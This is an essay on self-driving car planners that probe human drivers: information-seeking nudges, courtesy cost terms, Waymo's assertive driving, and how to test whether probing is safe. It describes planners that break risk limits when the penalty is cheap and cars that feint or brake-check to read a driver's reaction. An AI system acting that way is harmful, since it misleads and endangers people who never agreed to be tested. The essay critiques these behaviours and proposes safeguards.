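Planners that appear to use constraints may also use penalties. Wang and colleagues let their 2026 planner violate its risk limit for a fixed penalty per unit, and 0.9% of the full planner's runs in the ablation ended in a collision. Engineers often soften limits this way because a strict limit can leave the planner with no plan, for example when another vehicle cuts in. The size of the penalty determines how firm the limit is. If moving a metre closer to another vehicle can never improve the planner's score by more than 5 units, a penalty above 5 per metre keeps the planner within the limit whenever possible. With a lower penalty, the planner may break the limit just to improve its score.

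Even strict safety rules have to assume some reasonable behavior from everyone on the road. NVIDIA's *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* describes a car between two others on a highway. If the front car brakes while the rear car keeps accelerating, the middle car cannot avoid a collision. A car required to stay safe whatever the others did could not drive at speed in congested traffic.

But a car has much more choice about probing than about being in traffic. It can therefore follow a stricter rule for probes than for the rest of its driving, and probe only if it could still avoid a collision if the driver didn't react. This rule would allow the braking test above with a 15-metre gap and an early retreat, if traffic ahead left the car room to speed up again. It would forbid the same test with a 7-metre gap, because the gap shrinks by 8 metres before the two speeds match again.

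### Who gains and who bears the risk

When a probe works, the car's passenger usually gets the benefit. In the lane-change example, a nudge raises the car's average reward from 2 to 3.2, and none of that increase goes to the driver who had to slow down. But when the car in Sadigh's thesis made room to find out whether a driver wanted to merge, it helped that driver merge sooner. People waiting behind a hesitant car also benefit if it gets moving.

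Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, propose a way to include the other driver's losses in the planner's score. They observe that planners which merely kept out of people's way were too conservative to be selfish, while planners that account for people's reactions have begun to cut in or inch forward to go first. Their courtesy term measures how much worse off the car's plan a leaves the driver:

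courtesy cost = max( 0, C(a) − C₀ ).

Here C(a) is the driver's cost under the car's plan, and C₀ is what it would have been in a reference case. The car's penalty can't go below zero, so the car gets no credit for making the driver better off. Sun and colleagues justify this by noting that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

The choice of reference case can affect what the car does. Sun and colleagues consider three: the car isn't there, the car does everything it can to help, or the car carries on as before. In one simulation, the human driver wants to turn right as the car approaches from their left. If the reference case is that the car carries on, it can go first with no courtesy cost, because the driver would have had to wait anyway. With either of the other two, it slows down to let the driver go. In their simulated lane changes, all three give the same result. As the weight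 on courtesy rises, the car leaves a larger gap when it merges, and when the driver is going faster, it merges behind them.

In the lane-change example, a nudge raises the chance that the driver slows from 12.5% to 55%. If the driver loses 2 units by slowing, the nudge makes them lose an extra 0.85 on average. A car that weighted this loss equally with its own reward would still nudge, because it gains 1.2. It would keep its lane if it weighted the driver's loss about one and a half times as heavily as its own reward.

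Adding courtesy to the 2016 planner, though, would make the car least courteous to distracted drivers, who are in the most danger. The planner models a distracted driver as someone who cares less about avoiding collisions, so it would count crowding them as less harmful than crowding an attentive driver. A designer could avoid this by using the model of a distracted driver to predict the driver's actions, but the model of an attentive driver to measure the harm to them.

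Both methods test drivers who haven't agreed to take part, whereas the passenger at least chose to ride in the car. One reply is that drivers don't individually agree to be overtaken or merged in front of either. They rely on traffic law and shared expectations, and they already probe one another within those limits. Sadigh gives the example of a driver who starts nudging into the next lane, which leads the cars there to slow down. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, she and her colleagues argue that cars which only keep out of the way may be physically safe but are defensive and hard for others to read.

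This is a good defence of movements that other drivers expect, but a weaker one for movements that only make sense as tests. It also overlooks the difference in scale between one driver and a fleet. Suppose one nudge in a million leads to contact. A person who nudges ten times a day for 50 years has about a one in six chance of ever causing contact. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each nudge ten times a day would cause about 11 contacts a year. The risk per nudge is the same, but the company chooses that risk once for everyone its cars will meet, and it can measure the results in a way that no individual driver can.

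Hesitation also puts people at risk. The Conversation's *Driverless cars* reports that automated cars tend to stop in the middle of the road as soon as they detect a problem, which isn't always safe and can cause bigger problems. In CBS News' *Waymo riders defend robotaxis as new incidents raise safety questions in Dallas*, videos show driverless taxis stopping in oncoming traffic and near train tracks. Waymo, which operates the taxis, told CBS that the stops were controlled and that no riders were inside. These incidents show that stopping isn't automatically the cautious choice, but not that probing would have prevented them, since a car can stop for many reasons other than uncertainty about a driver.

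### Requests and feints

People read meaning into how a vehicle moves. Barry Brown, who studies how automated cars interact with people, says in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) that drivers show their intentions by slowing down or speeding up. In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024), he explains that drivers can combine elements of movement to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests. A nudge towards the next lane, for example, usually works as a request to merge.

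If the car plans to merge when the driver makes room, the nudge is a real request, and the car learns about the driver from their response. If the car doesn't plan to merge, the nudge is a *feint*. The driver slows down unnecessarily and wrongly believes the car was about to merge.

An information bonus can make the car feint. In the example with the slow truck, the car will merge behind the driver whatever happens, yet a planner with a λ of 1 still nudges as if to merge ahead. Implicit dual control avoids this feint because it probes only when the driver's reaction could change what the car does next. But it could still mislead a driver. For example, a car could nudge left just to check whether the driver is awake, then use the reaction to decide when to brake.

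Each of the 2016 probes can be a request or a feint, depending on what the car does next. Inching into an intersection is a request if the car goes when the other driver gives way. The car that made room for a merging driver was offering the space, and it left the space open long enough for the driver to take it. Braking to see whether the driver behind is paying attention is the hardest to defend, because brake lights normally mean that something ahead requires the car to slow, and here nothing does. Drivers call this brake checking and tend to take it as hostile.

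Frequent feints also give attentive drivers less reason to slow for any nudge, including real requests. In the lane-change example, the nudge stops being worthwhile once these drivers slow only 60% of the time, so a fleet that feints often could make its own real requests useless.

Designers could rule out most feints by letting the planner make a probing movement only if it begins a manoeuvre that the car would complete if the driver cooperated. The car would lose some information, but mostly information it could have obtained only by misleading someone.

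### What people have made of assertive cars

Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people accept being probed, but they warn that people might not always react positively. We can't tell from the 2016 experiment whether someone who slowed down found the car polite, rude or frightening. Studies that directly measure how people feel about being probed are hard to find.

Video of automated cars in traffic provides some indirect evidence. Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analyzed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos (University of Copenhagen, 2023). They studied individual encounters closely, which suits the question of how people interpret a car's movements. However, the footage can't show how often misunderstandings happen, because people choose which videos to post.

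The best-documented change in a deployed fleet is Waymo's. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), in the Wall Street Journal, reports that the cars used to wait for everyone else at stop signs and have become much bolder in San Francisco. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in such a busy city, and that cars disrupt traffic when they are too passive. In the NPR interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley added that Waymo denies intending to make its cars bend the rules.

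The few people Bindley interviewed disagreed about the change. A frequent passenger now takes the cars downtown, where she used to find them too clumsy, though she has sometimes thought they passed "really close" to other vehicles. A pedestrian was "taken off guard" when a car started to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front. Another resident dislikes getting stuck behind an overcautious car but doesn't entirely trust the cars to judge when a risk is acceptable.

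None of this shows that Waymo's cars probe drivers. Neither Bindley's article nor the NPR interview mentions planning moves to gain information. A car may inch forward because its designers increased the reward for progress, because it learned from human drivers who do so, or because it predicts that others will yield. To show that a car was probing, an outside observer would need evidence that, in otherwise identical traffic, it moves differently when it is uncertain about a driver than when it isn't. Company documents on how the planner values information would be more direct evidence.

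More general complaints are even weaker evidence about probing, because people can be annoyed with robotaxis for many reasons without having felt tested by one. Readers who wrote in for Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) described cars that freeze or overreact to minor obstacles and cause traffic jams, which is the opposite of assertiveness. The Los Angeles Times column *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026) lists recalls over construction zones, flooded roads and collisions with gates and poles, along with neighbors kept awake by honking.

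Assertive driving can also go wrong when the car misunderstands other people's signals. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* describes a video of two police cars weaving across a highway to slow traffic before it reached workers on the road. A Waymo tried to pass them on the left until they moved to block it. The video doesn't show what the car inferred, but most human drivers would have recognized the weaving as an instruction.

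Waymo says that its cars have had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers. If the comparison is fair, this is strong evidence that the fleet is safe overall. But the figure covers all kinds of driving, presumably including many miles from before the cars became more assertive, and it doesn't count the times another driver brakes hard to avoid a crash. Traffic enforcement has a similar gap. When Bindley wrote her article, police in California could not ticket a car without a driver, although the law was due to change. After the change, police could ticket a car for an illegal U-turn, but probably not for a lawful nudge that frightens someone.

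### Evidence that a probing policy is safe enough

Researchers would first need to report near-misses separately for each kind of driver. Suppose one driver in 20 is distracted, and a probe leads to a near-miss with 5% of distracted drivers and 0.1% of attentive ones. The overall rate is only 0.35%, even though distracted drivers face 50 times the risk that attentive drivers do. Chen and colleagues' one-second threshold for a near-miss would be a reasonable starting point.

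Showing that near-misses are rare takes many probes. If researchers see no near-misses in n independent probes, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.1% for distracted drivers, they would need 3,000 probes of distracted drivers with no near-misses. If one driver in 20 is distracted, that means about 60,000 probes, plus a way to tell which drivers were distracted. They would also need to measure the near-miss rate for a car that doesn't probe, since waiting at the end of a ramp can cause near-misses too.

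The count has to include the vehicles behind the tested driver. If that driver brakes at 2 metres per second squared in response to a probe, and each following driver reacts a little late and brakes 20% harder than the one in front, the fourth driver behind brakes at more than 4 metres per second squared. Sunberg and Kochenderfer classed braking that hard as unsafe, and the fourth driver may never have seen the self-driving car. Wang and colleagues tested their 2026 planner with only one other vehicle, so their results can't show this effect. The earlier planner by Wang, Lyu and Dolan reduced braking and acceleration in the surrounding traffic, but it was helping a driver change lanes.

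Tests should also include people who don't fit the planner's model, such as drivers who swerve instead of braking, freeze, or speed up to block the car. In her doctoral dissertation, Bajcsy warns that robots that rely blindly on models learned from data may confidently plan unsafe behavior around people. Swerving is especially important to test because it can endanger someone in a third lane who wasn't part of the encounter.

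Most of this work would have to begin in simulators and on closed tracks, where participants can agree in advance to unexpected events without knowing when they will come. A trial on public roads would test drivers who had not agreed to it, which is the problem the trial was meant to study. Researchers could reduce that problem by limiting road trials to merges the car has to make anyway, using movements that are common among human drivers.

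Researchers should also ask participants afterwards what they thought the car was trying to do, whether it startled them, and whether they would have minded the same movement from a human driver. The drivers behind should answer the same questions. A passenger's approval can't substitute for theirs, because the passenger gets the faster trip.
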